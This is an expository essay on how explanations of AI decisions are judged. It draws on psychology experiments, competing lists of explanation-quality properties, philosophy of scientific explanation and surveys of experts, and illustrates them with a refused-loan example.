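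These explanations differed in many ways, so Zemla and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with 90 people. One of its six questions was why China's population kept growing despite the one-child policy. One answer cited exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families. Another cited longer lives and wealthy couples who could afford the fines. A third joined the two answers. For all six questions, the joined answer got a higher average rating than its two parts, though it beat the better part by a statistically significant margin for only three. Overall, 75 of the 90 participants rated the joined answers higher. The joined answers were also longer and seemed more detailed, so the experiment does not fully separate a preference for more causes from a preference for more detail.

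The two sets of results are easier to reconcile with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation once the outcome is known:

P(explanation | outcome) ∝ P(explanation) × P(outcome | explanation).

The first term on the right is how likely the explanation was to begin with, and the second is how likely it makes the outcome. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) observe in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that simple explanations generally do better on the first term but often account for the data less well. Suppose a shop closes. There was a 30 percent chance that only its rent would rise, in which case it had a 10 percent chance of closing. There was a 10 percent chance that its rent would rise and it would lose customers, in which case it had a 60 percent chance of closing. Multiplying these gives 0.03 for the first explanation and 0.06 for the second,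 so the explanation with two causes is twice as likely.

An extra cause could not make the symptoms more likely on Lombrozo's planet, because each explanation already made them certain. Her participants also had to decide which diseases the patient had, whereas Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate an account of why something happened. Zemla's team suggests that people wanted enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. If so, readers were mainly judging how well the causes would produce the outcome, and may have taken for granted that the causes were real.

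*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found that their preference for simple explanations depended on how the causes and effects were connected. The preference was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes for two independent effects, as in the alien experiments. It was modest when they chose between one cause and two causes that together were enough to produce a single effect. In a third arrangement, people preferred the complex explanation.

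An older study by Leddo and colleagues, which Miller describes, found a similar reversal for people's actions. Participants thought "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" was a more likely explanation of why Fred went to a restaurant than either fact alone, although two facts together can't be more probable than either one alone. When an action had failed or was incomplete, they thought a single cause was the better explanation.

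A formula that always gives higher scores to explanations with fewer features will therefore match people's preferences for some questions but not others. For example, a loan applicant who hears that a single missed payment led to the refusal may well wonder why one was enough.

### Different people, goals and cultures

People also differ in how much detail they want. Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues studied this in *Explanation Fiends and Foes* (2013), using descriptions of unfamiliar products. They gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions that each bring an easy but wrong answer to mind. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the easy answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

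A university press release, *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, new study says* (2012), describes the experiments. In the first, 127 people read about four products at four levels of detail and rated how well they understood them. High scorers on the test felt they understood best with the most detail, while low scorers felt they understood better with less. A second experiment, with 223 people, found the same pattern in how much they preferred a premium product to a cheaper generic one. A third showed that the two groups differed only in their response to details about how a product works.

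*Consumers differ in desire for explanation, says new CU-Brown University study* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2012) includes a short and a long description of one of the products, a tinted food wrapper. According to the short one, the wrapper's white colouring protects food from light that would spoil it. According to the long one, atoms in the tint oscillate when light hits them, absorbing its energy and reflecting it away before it can break the bonds between amino acids in the food. Low scorers, the larger group, liked the short description, while high scorers liked the long one. An explanation of an AI system written at one level of detail could divide its readers in the same way, although these experiments covered only consumer products.

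What people want to do with an explanation also affects their judgement of it. Miller describes experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues in which each participant had to find the causes of organisms' traits, sort organisms into groups, or say what the traits were for. Participants then rated different kinds of explanation, and preferred the kind that matched their task. For example, someone sorting birds might prefer to hear that a bird has a long beak because it is a woodpecker, while someone studying what beaks are for might prefer to hear that the long beak helps it reach insects.

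In their review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky and colleagues add that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task, citing Franklin and Lagnado (2022), and with cultural background, citing Peters and Carman (2024). They do not say how large either effect is. Still, the variation with culture is a reason for caution about the experiments on simplicity, because Lombrozo's participants were students at an elite university and Zemla and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States.

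### Feeling that one understands

Many studies of explanations ask people how well they understand something, but people are often wrong about this. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work, step by step. After trying, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

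Fernbach and colleagues used the same technique in their last experiment. Participants read a shallow explanation of a product, and some then had to explain the product themselves. Low scorers on the reflection test started out confident but rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the product. The price they would pay also fell, from $8 to less than $6. High scorers were more cautious from the start and did not change their ratings, but the price they would pay rose from less than $6 to about $8.50.

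The illusion may also explain why some people dislike detail. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that a detailed description makes low scorers aware of how little they understand. If so, readers could rate a detailed explanation lower because it gave them a more realistic view of their own understanding, and an evaluation based on ratings would favour an explanation that left the illusion intact.

The same problem arises when an experimenter asks users of an AI system to rate how well they understand how it reached a decision. A high rating could mean that the explanation helped them understand, or only that it sounded familiar and raised no awkward questions. Asking users to explain the decision in their own words, or to predict the system's output for a different case, would help distinguish these possibilities.

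### Preferences and truth

Simplicity, coherence and breadth each appealed to many people in these experiments, but none appealed to everyone or for every question. Even if everyone preferred an explanation, that would not show it was true. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), 255 people compared good explanations with bad ones. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In a further study with 159 people, any reference to the brain worked just as well, even without technical jargon.

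People can also like an explanation that includes a false cause. One explanation in the study by Zemla and colleagues partly attributed China's population growth to a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the one-child policy began. Participants had to say how good the explanation was, but they did not have to judge or check whether its causes were real.

Choosing an explanation may change how people remember the evidence. In Lombrozo's third experiment, participants who had seen individual aliens tested for each disease later estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease affected just under 7 percent of the aliens. When the odds were two to one against it, people who had chosen it anyway estimated 19 percent on average, while everyone else estimated 8 percent. At ten to one against, the estimates were 29 and 10 percent, though that difference was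 not statistically significant by itself. The same people did not overestimate how common the other two diseases were.

They may have chosen the single disease because they already remembered it as common. Lombrozo thinks this unlikely, because the groups for whom the single disease was a reasonable choice should then have made the same memory errors, and they did not. If she is right, someone who accepts a simple but wrong explanation may later remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was.

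## The lists of properties a good explanation should have

Readers can judge whether an explanation is simple or fits what they already know, but they can't tell by reading it whether it matches the model or whether a nearly identical case would have received a different explanation. Researchers who want to evaluate all these qualities have mostly written lists of separate properties. The lists overlap a good deal, but some words mean different things in different lists.

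### One word for several ideas

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. (He is not the philosopher Peter Lipton, who wrote about facts and foils.) Many papers treated interpretability as a single quality that a model either has or lacks, and papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. Lipton concluded that they shared no definition, not even an unwritten one, because they gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and different accounts of what makes a model interpretable.

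Lipton found five reasons people wanted explanations of models: to trust a model, find causes in the data, know whether the model would work in new conditions, get information for their own decisions, or check that decisions were fair. If trust only means confidence that a model performs well, measuring its accuracy is enough, without an explanation. But accuracy on past data is weak evidence that a model will work in new conditions. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given such patients less care, and the prediction would no longer have held.

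Accounts of what makes a model interpretable varied just as much. Some papers meant *transparency*, or understanding how the model works, which Lipton divides into three kinds:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

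Other papers used "interpretability" to mean post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without showing how the model works. People are interpretable only in this sense, because they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can work through the calculations in their brains.

Lipton used these distinctions to question the common claim that linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, are more interpretable than deep neural networks. Linear models do have algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of features, and its weights may be misleading. For example, the weight connecting vaccination with the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton therefore wanted anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they are using.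 The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still found no universal consensus on exact definitions, although it described the rough meaning as undisputed.

### Four lists and how researchers made them

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, compiled one of the longest lists. They collected criteria that other researchers in computer science and the social sciences had proposed or had used without stating them, and merged those that differed only in name, leaving 36 requirements. They want every explanation method to come with a fact sheet covering all 36. About half the entries describe a method without rating it, such as the kinds of model it works on and its intended audience. Others are qualities that few other lists mention, such as a preference for recent events. If a lender refuses an applicant because they have three loans, and repaying any one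 of them would be enough, people find it most natural to hear about the latest loan. The list also covers how much an explanation reveals about the model. A counterfactual can reveal the exact threshold a model uses, which could help someone copy or game the model.

Nauta and colleagues drew their twelve "Co-12" properties from earlier discussions of explanation quality. They grouped different terms for the same idea, tried to minimise overlap, and then used the properties to sort the evaluation methods in 361 papers. Six properties concern an explanation's content, three its presentation and three its user. One of the twelve is *contrastivity*, which draws on Miller's work on foils. For example, an explanation of why a picture shows a crow should differ from an explanation of why it might show a magpie. Another is *confidence*, or whether the explanation includes information about probability.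 Researchers disagree about how useful this is, because people are bad at estimating probabilities.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, considered only properties that someone had expressed as a formula. They started with five years of papers on explainability from two major machine-learning conferences, followed the citations, and searched for the terms they found. Almost every formula fit into one of four categories. The most unusual is *homogeneity*, whether explanations are equally good for different groups. If a lender's explanations were less faithful for women than for men, women would have a worse basis for challenging a refusal.

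Dembinsky and colleagues compared earlier lists and kept properties that could in principle be measured without human participants and that concerned the explanation rather than the model. They excluded the model's fairness because it isn't a property of the explanation, but they could still include homogeneity, since a fair model can come with explanations that are worse for one group. Their seven properties include *coverage*, which is whether a method can produce an explanation for every input, and *efficiency*, which includes how long an explanation takes to compute. Nauta and colleagues had left out computing time because it doesn't affect the quality of the explanation.

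The table compares the four lists on ten qualities.

| What is wanted | Sokol and Flach (36 requirements) | Nauta and colleagues (12 properties) | Subhash and colleagues (4 properties) | Dembinsky and colleagues (7 properties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matches what the model does | soundness | correctness | faithfulness | fidelity |
| It accounts for much of what the model does | completeness, meaning reach beyond one case | completeness | part of faithfulness | part of fidelity |
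| It changes little between similar inputs | consistency | continuity | robustness | continuity |
| It is the same each time the method runs | stability | consistency | not among the four | consistency |
| It is short | parsimony | compactness | compactness | parsimony |
| It fits what the reader knows or expects | coherence | coherence | not among the four | plausibility |
| It is equally good for different groups | absent | absent | homogeneity | absent |
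| It is quick to compute | computational complexity | excluded | not among the four | efficiency |
| The reader can question or adjust it | interactiveness | controllability | not among the four | excluded |
| It does not leak private information | information leakage | excluded | not among the four | absent |

### Thirty reviews and 41 groups of measures

These four lists are a small sample. Dembinsky and colleagues tabulated 30 earlier reviews of explainable AI and the properties each used to classify measures. The table lists no properties for 14 of the reviews and between one and twelve for each of the other 16. Two pairs of reviews share a list.

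Faithfulness appears in 14 of these 16 reviews, as fidelity in six, faithfulness in five and correctness in three. Nine include stability, robustness or continuity. Nine include some form of brevity, under the names complexity, simplicity, sparsity and compactness. Beyond these, the lists have little in common. One consists of similarity, exactness and fruitfulness, and another of generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility. The lists differ partly because some reviews cover only one type of explanation or one field, such as climate science.

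Dembinsky and colleagues then sorted the more than 400 measures in the 362 publications into 41 groups, grouping together those that work in similar ways. This suggests that much of the variety comes from new versions of existing tests. The measures in the largest group, which come from 119 publications, compare explanations with an answer that researchers built into artificial data or that people supplied. Eight groups each come from a single publication.

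The groups of measures are spread unevenly across the seven properties. Eighteen measure fidelity and three more partly do, while 12 measure plausibility and only one measures efficiency. Fidelity has so many because it is important, but this means that researchers who agree explanations should be faithful still have about twenty kinds of test to choose from. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score.

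### What "completeness" means

Suppose the lender from the earlier example sends its two-reason notice, which lists the delinquency and the inquiries but not the short credit history or the high utilization. Whether the notice is complete depends on whose definition of "complete" is used.

Nauta and colleagues call an explanation correct if it contains "nothing but the truth" and complete if it contains "the whole truth". The notice is correct but incomplete, because it omits two features that raised the score. Nauta and colleagues also distinguish between *reasoning-completeness*, or how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes, and *output-completeness*, or how well it accounts for the model's outputs. A printout of all ten billion operations in ResNet would be reasoning-complete. A small model trained only to copy ResNet's labels could be output-complete without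 describing ResNet's internal workings.

Other researchers call an attribution complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline. Subhash and colleagues class this as a form of faithfulness. The Shapley values for the refused applicant meet this definition because they add up to 9.5 points. But they don't show that history and utilization affect the score only when they occur together. An applicant who saw a 2 next to utilization would expect correcting it to lower the score by 2 points, but it would lower the score by 4. An invented attribution that assigned all 9.5 points to the inquiries would also add up correctly, so this kind of completeness is by itself weak evidence that an explanation is true.

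Sokol and Flach use "completeness" to mean how well an explanation applies beyond the case it was made for. They suggest measuring it by dividing the number of cases the explanation applies to by the total number of cases. If the reasons in the notice explained 200 of the lender's 1,000 refusals, its completeness would be 0.2. A full and accurate account of one unusual refusal could score close to zero.

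Completeness can also be part of faithfulness, or the whole of it. Some older work defined fidelity as capturing all the information in a model. Dembinsky and colleagues combine correctness and completeness under fidelity because the two are hard to test separately, and because omitting an important feature misrepresents the model just as including an irrelevant one does. This is a reasonable way to sort measures, but a single fidelity score doesn't show which of these errors an explanation makes, and the difference matters to the people using it. Subhash and colleagues point out that a scientist looking for new interactions between proteins can weed out false leads but can't recover one that the explanation omitted. For a loan applicant, an irrelevant feature can be the bigger problem, because they might spend a year fixing something that didn't affect the decision.

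*Coverage* would be a clearer word for how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, but Dembinsky and colleagues already use it for something else.

Papers also classify the same test under different properties. One common test runs the original model and a simple model that imitates it on the same inputs, and counts how often their outputs agree. Sokol and Flach treat this as a test of soundness, and Subhash and colleagues as a test of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues call the test "fidelity" but list it under output-completeness, separately from correctness. Someone who groups results by property name could therefore count the same experiment under two headings.

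### What "stability" means

*Stability*, *robustness* and *continuity* are the usual names for roughly the same property. If two applicants have almost identical records and the model treats them almost identically, they should receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" because "robustness" also describes models whose predictions don't change easily, and the explanations of such a model can still vary a lot.

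A second idea is that a method should give the same explanation every time it runs on the same case, which methods that rely on random samples may not do. Dembinsky and colleagues call this consistency. Sokol and Flach call it stability, and use "consistent" for explanations that are similar for similar cases. A method that is "consistent but not stable" on Sokol and Flach's list would therefore be "continuous but not consistent" on Dembinsky and colleagues' list.

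The lists also conflict on whether explanations of different models should be comparable when the models give the same output. Suppose a lender trains two models on the same records and both refuse the same applicant. Sokol and Flach think the explanations should be comparable, because ideally an explanation should reflect the phenomenon being modelled and not a quirk of one model. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can reach the same output by different reasoning. The two views correspond to the two meanings of "ground truth" for an explanation. Someone studying why people default has good reason to worry if the two explanations point to different causes. But an applicant asking why a particular model refused them needs to know how that model reached its decision, even if the other model reached it differently.

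In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, a saliency map should change when the model's parameters are randomized or its training labels are shuffled. Subhash and colleagues discuss both tests under robustness, although a large change is the good result in these tests. Nauta and colleagues list the parameter test under correctness and the label test under contrastivity.

### What a formula can measure without a reader

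Given a model and a method for explaining it, a computer can measure how long an explanation takes to produce, how many features it contains, whether it changes between runs, and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. It can also test faithfulness by altering the features the explanation marks as important and measuring how the output changes, though researchers disagree about how to run this test.

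Some of these measurements don't involve the model. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, 13 of their 41 groups examine only the explanation and the input. Another 13 also observe the model's outputs or internal activity. Seven alter the input, six alter the model, and two require a model or dataset for which the researchers already know the right explanation.

Properties that involve understanding are harder to measure. Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the mental effort an explanation requires, but found that the formulas for it all measure some kind of size. A notice that reads "high utilization" is very short, but it means little to an applicant who has never heard the term. Nauta and colleagues use a separate property, *covariate complexity*, for whether people can understand the features in an explanation.

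Measuring plausibility also requires people, even if they don't take part in the evaluation. Researchers usually compare the explanation with an answer that people gave in advance, such as an outline they drew around the bird in a picture. The score depends on what those people expected. If the model recognised the bird by the branch it was sitting on, a faithful explanation would point to the branch and score badly. Sokol and Flach go further and say that a system can only be coherent with a reader's beliefs if it contains some representation of those beliefs.

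Other properties can't be assessed without considering a particular reader. Nauta and colleagues include *context*, which is whether an explanation is relevant to the user's needs, and *controllability*, which is whether the user can correct or interact with it. Dembinsky and colleagues dropped both, mainly because they could not measure them without users. Subhash and colleagues require every property to have a formula, which has a similar effect. They say exact definitions let them reduce Nauta's twelve properties to four, but part of the reduction comes from leaving out properties that depend on the user. Someone who used only the shorter lists could easily overlook whether an explanation was useful to anyone.

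### Whether longer lists bring agreement closer

Researchers want more than one property because a poor explanation can still have some of them. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a heat map covering a whole picture would include every region that mattered but would be neither short nor correct. A method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable and could be very short, but it would give no information about individual decisions.

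A long list is also useful as a checklist. After LIME came out, studies found that its explanations could be unstable. Sokol and Flach think LIME's designers could have avoided some of its problems if a list like theirs had existed.

But a longer list also gives researchers more ways to choose a favourable test. Among the papers Nauta and colleagues reviewed that introduced a method and measured its quality, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties. That property was often coherence, which can be high even when an explanation has nothing to do with how the model works. Two such papers could both report good explanations without testing the same property, and adding more properties to the list would not make their results easier to compare.

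All four lists in the table include faithfulness, similarity between explanations of similar cases, and brevity, which are also the most common properties in the 16 earlier lists. Even for these three properties, researchers agree more about which ideas matter than about how to measure them. Plausibility is on three of the four lists, but researchers disagree about whether it makes an explanation better in itself or only makes people more willing to accept it.

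A list of properties also doesn't show which ones matter most. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a rough order, with fidelity first because an explanation without it could be completely arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, followed by parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They accept that some uses will call for different weights or for ignoring some of the properties altogether.

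## Whether a good explanation depends on who asks and why

If how much faithfulness, brevity and the other properties matter depends on how an explanation is used, perhaps an explanation can only be good for someone's purpose. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s. Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), defined explanation without mentioning anyone who receives one. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), defined it as an answer to a question, so it depends on what someone asked.

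### Explanation as a relation between statements

For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation connects a sentence describing what happened (the *explanandum*) to a set of sentences that account for it (the *explanans*). Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury briefly drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. General laws about the two materials, together with the facts about this thermometer, logically imply both the drop and the rise.

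They set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans includes general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Someone could, at least in principle, test the explanans by experiment or observation.
4. The sentences in the explanans are true.

The refused loan fits this pattern if the lender's scoring rule counts as a law, though that stretches the word, because the rule describes one company's software. Suppose again that the applicant needed a score 3.5 points lower. The four problems on the record add 9.5 points to the score of the approved profile, so the lender must accept anyone up to 6 points above that profile. The rule, the cut-off and the four problems together imply the refusal. The notice that lists only the delinquency and the inquiries fails the first condition, because those two problems add only 5.5 points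 and an applicant with no others would have received the loan.

Hempel and Oppenheim call accounts like this incomplete. Their example is the explanation that a car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, and they held that a fully adequate explanation would have allowed a prediction if known in time.

Hempel and Oppenheim deliberately left the reader out of their account of explanation. People often feel that they understand something when it is put in familiar terms, but the law of gravitation explains why objects fall even though it is less familiar than falling objects. The feeling of understanding can also support opposite accounts. After heavy bombing, it seems just as understandable that a town's people lost heart as that they became defiant. Familiarity also varies between people and over time, so Hempel and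 Oppenheim rejected it as a standard. They also required the statements that make up an explanation to be true. If new evidence shows that those statements are false, they never were a correct explanation, however well the earlier evidence supported them. By this standard, a notice that misdescribed the model never explained the refusal, even if it satisfied the applicant.

However, an argument can meet all four conditions without explaining its conclusion. Suppose the lender sends refusal letters only to people it has refused. The refusal then follows from this regularity and the fact that the applicant received a letter, but the letter doesn't explain the refusal. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a falling barometer, from which someone can infer a storm, and a flagpole's shadow, from which someone can work out the flagpole's height.

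The conditions also allow more than one explanation of the same decision. The delinquency, short history and high utilization add 7 points, and the inquiries, short history and high utilization add 6.5. Either set is enough to imply the refusal, so the lender can't decide by logic alone which one to send.

### Too many causes

On Wesley Salmon's causal account, an explanation should trace the causal processes that led to an event. If two things tend to occur together, like a falling barometer and a storm, it should trace them to a common cause, here the state of the atmosphere. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon notes that Hempel's account treats an explanation as an argument, and that a good argument can contain irrelevant facts. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, but the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery if they would have recovered without it.

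Van Fraassen objected that some scientific explanations don't trace any process. Boyle's law, for instance, relates a gas's temperature, pressure and volume at a single moment. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives a causal account that handles such cases better. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened to change the factors it cites. On this account, the utilization explains the refusal because correcting it would have reversed the decision, which tearing up the letter would not have done.

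The reader still plays no role in these accounts. Whether the model would have approved the applicant with lower credit utilization is a fact about the model, and it is the same for the applicant, the lender and a judge.

But these accounts do not settle which of an event's many causes to report. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician might attribute a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning.

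Van Fraassen argues that, in one sense, these answers can't be combined. The planner takes the bad brakes for granted and considers what would have happened if the driver had been able to see, while the mechanic takes the shrubbery for granted and considers what would have happened with good brakes.

In the same way, people can differ in which causes of the refused loan they treat as fixed. The applicant wants to know how the same model would have responded to a different record. A regulator may want to know what a different model would have decided about this applicant, perhaps one that doesn't penalize people for living in a certain district. An engineer may want to know whether different training data would have produced a different model. A correct answer for one of them may be useless to the others, even though all three are asking about causes of the same refusal.

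### Explanation as an answer

Van Fraassen concluded that a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He identified a question *Q* with three things:

*Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩*

*Pₖ* is the *topic*, the fact the question is about. *X* is the *contrast class*, a set containing the topic and its alternatives, which Miller and Peter Lipton call foils. *R* is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. An answer has the form "*Pₖ*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Whoever gives it claims that *Pₖ* is true, that the alternatives are false, that *A* is true, and that *A* is the sort of reason the questioner wants.

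The same question can be asked with different relevance relations. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants an answer like "because we are expecting company". If he and his son are rewiring the house, he may instead want to hear that the switch is closed and current is passing through it.

Whether a question has an answer can depend on its contrast class. Paresis is a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it rather than his brothers, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the other members of his country club also had untreated syphilis, there may be no answer to why he has paresis and they don't. Sometimes the question is mistaken. If an applicant asks why the lender refused them but not their neighbour, and the lender refused the neighbour too, the applicant needs a correction rather than an explanation.

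Van Fraassen then proposes evaluating an answer in three ways, by how likely *A* is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. He imagines a thousand possible outcomes, ten of which have a probability of about 0.099 each, while the rest are extremely unlikely. An answer then lowers the probability of one of the ten to 0.090 and puts every other outcome at about 0.001. That outcome is now slightly less probable, but it is about a hundred times more likely than any alternative, whereas before it was tied with nine of them.

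He uses a case of apparent discrimination to show how to compare answers. A university admits a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, so "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women more often apply to the departments that reject most applicants. Once someone knows that Janet applied to study history, her sex doesn't change her estimated chance of rejection. Her choice of department is therefore the better answer, whatever the person asking hoped to hear. A regulator comparing a lender's refusal rates would need to look for the same pattern.

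### How much depends on the asker

Van Fraassen thought that context could even reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story, a tower's shadow spoils a terrace. The owner explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower. A housemaid later explains the height by the shadow. She says the owner killed a woman he loved, and built the tower high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first declared his love, at every sunset. A defender of causal accounts can reply that the owner's wish for such a shadow came before the tower and caused its height.

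Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, raise a more general objection. If nothing restricts the relevance relation, anything can explain anything. An astrologer could stipulate that the positions of the planets are the relevant sort of reason, and a true statement about Saturn would then explain the refused loan. If van Fraassen adds restrictions to prevent this, he has to admit what he wanted to deny, that explanatory power is an objective virtue of theories beyond their fit with observations.

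Van Fraassen does restrict which factors can be relevant to an explanation. They must be scientifically relevant, and context then selects among them. His tests for evaluating answers would also count against the astrologer, because nothing in accepted science suggests that Saturn affects credit scores. This brings him close to the second half of Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma. But he avoided that half because of his view about the aims of science, which someone evaluating explanations of a lender's software doesn't need to share.

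For the refused loan, the two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. The purpose of the question affects which alternative the lender should compare the refusal with, what sort of reason to give and how much to include. It doesn't affect whether the model used the utilization figure, or whether a lower figure would have led to approval. Once the applicant has settled on a question, the lender's answer can be wrong even if it satisfies the applicant. Van Fraassen requires a true answer, as Hempel and Oppenheim do. But he also thinks context affects how strongly a reason favours the topic, because that depends on the background knowledge used to judge it. He admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to select that knowledge.

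### The same dispute about AI

Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that explanations should suit their audience. The purpose of explaining a model or a decision is to help the people concerned understand it, so in Páez's view explainable AI has no well-defined goal until researchers say what understanding is. Philosophers usually require explanations to be true, but Páez thinks this is impossible for many machine-learning models. A simplified account can still help people understand, so Páez favours simpler models that approximate the original, chosen for the people who will use them.

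The best argument for this view is that the models are too large for anyone to take in. ResNet performs ten billion operations, so any account a person can read will omit or distort most of them, and which distortions matter depends on what the reader plans to do. The reply is that how closely an account matches the model doesn't depend on the reader. If a small model imitates ResNet, its labels might match ResNet's on 95 percent of pictures or only 60 percent. The reader's purpose determines only whether that figure is high enough. Without some such check against the model, it would be hard to tell a useful simplification from one that is merely reassuring.

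In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that whether something is an explanation does not depend on its audience. They argue that researchers don't need special accounts of explanation for neural networks, because four familiar philosophical accounts, including Hempel's and Salmon's, apply to networks as they do to other phenomena. On their view, a more complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. They use *interpretation* for the separate step of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

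Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher treat explanation as independent of the audience, which separates being hard to understand from being false. A mathematical proof is still a proof if only a few specialists can follow it, and making a false account of a model simple enough for everyone to follow doesn't make it true. The drawback is that a complete printout of a model's operations could count as an explanation, although it would be useless to a loan applicant. Most disputes in explainable AI would then be about interpretation, which does depend on the audience, so anyone evaluating a refusal notice still has to consider who will read it.

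Maya Krishnan doubts that the field needs to settle the matter. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. That purpose can often be achieved in other ways. For example, a regulator could give a lender's model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's district and count how often the model treats them differently. The regulator would then learn whether the model penalizes applicants for their district, without needing an explanation of any individual decision.

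This argument is strong when the purpose concerns the model's overall behaviour, but weaker when a person wants to contest a decision. Tests on paired applications would not show the refused applicant that the utilization figure was decisive, so the applicant would have no particular reason to check it for errors. The applicant needs an explanation, and it is hard to see what could replace it.

### What experts and users say they want

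Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which qualities matter for which purposes. They drew twelve criteria from earlier work, relying heavily on Sokol and Flach's list and another review. Faithfulness, stability, compactness and coherence have roughly their usual meanings. *Completeness* means that the explanation covers everything the AI uses, or helps people understand many recommendations. The other seven are:

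- *Uncertainty*: the explanation reflects how confident the AI is.
- *Interactivity*: it can answer follow-up questions.
- *Translucence*: it is open about its own limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds.
- *Comprehensibility*: it is easy to understand.
- *Actionability*: it helps people decide what to do next.
- *Novelty*: it tells people something new or surprising.
- *Personalization*: it suits their needs and preferences.

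The first survey went to 35 experts on explainable AI (32 researchers and three data scientists). Each considered one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. They rated how important each criterion was, from 1 to 5, for up to six purposes.

The second survey covered only the investment application. Liao and colleagues recruited crowd workers who owned financial assets and taught them the criteria using examples from a film recommender. They excluded five people who finished in under ten minutes, which left 32. The crowd workers did not rate the criteria for the purpose of improving a model, because most had no experience with that.

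The table gives the highest average ratings from each group.

| Purpose | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, uncertainty 4.24 | not asked |
| Assessing what the AI can do | translucence 4.40, uncertainty 4.29, comprehensibility 4.20 | comprehensibility 4.28, personalization 4.28, uncertainty 4.19 |
| Making a decision with its help | interactivity 4.29, uncertainty 4.26, faithfulness 4.14 | uncertainty 4.38, translucence 4.38, faithfulness 4.31 |
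| Adjusting how it works for the user | uncertainty 4.31, interactivity 4.31, translucence 4.29 | translucence 4.44, faithfulness 4.38, uncertainty 4.38 |
| Learning about the subject | translucence 4.23, faithfulness 4.20, stability 4.17 | stability 4.38, faithfulness 4.28, uncertainty 4.25, comprehensibility 4.25 |
| Auditing the model | faithfulness 4.54, translucence 4.43, completeness 4.37 | faithfulness 4.78, translucence 4.28, completeness 4.19 |

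The experts' priorities varied significantly with the purpose. They did not vary significantly with the type of application, but the survey had only about seven experts per application and could easily have missed a difference.

The experts' ratings varied most for completeness, from 3.11 for making a decision to 4.37 for auditing. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, whereas someone making a decision mainly needs to know how certain the AI is. Ratings for faithfulness never fell below 4.09. This fits the philosophical argument quite well, since the experts always wanted a true explanation, but how much they wanted it to cover depended on the purpose. The pattern is less clear among the crowd workers, whose ratings varied most for personalization.

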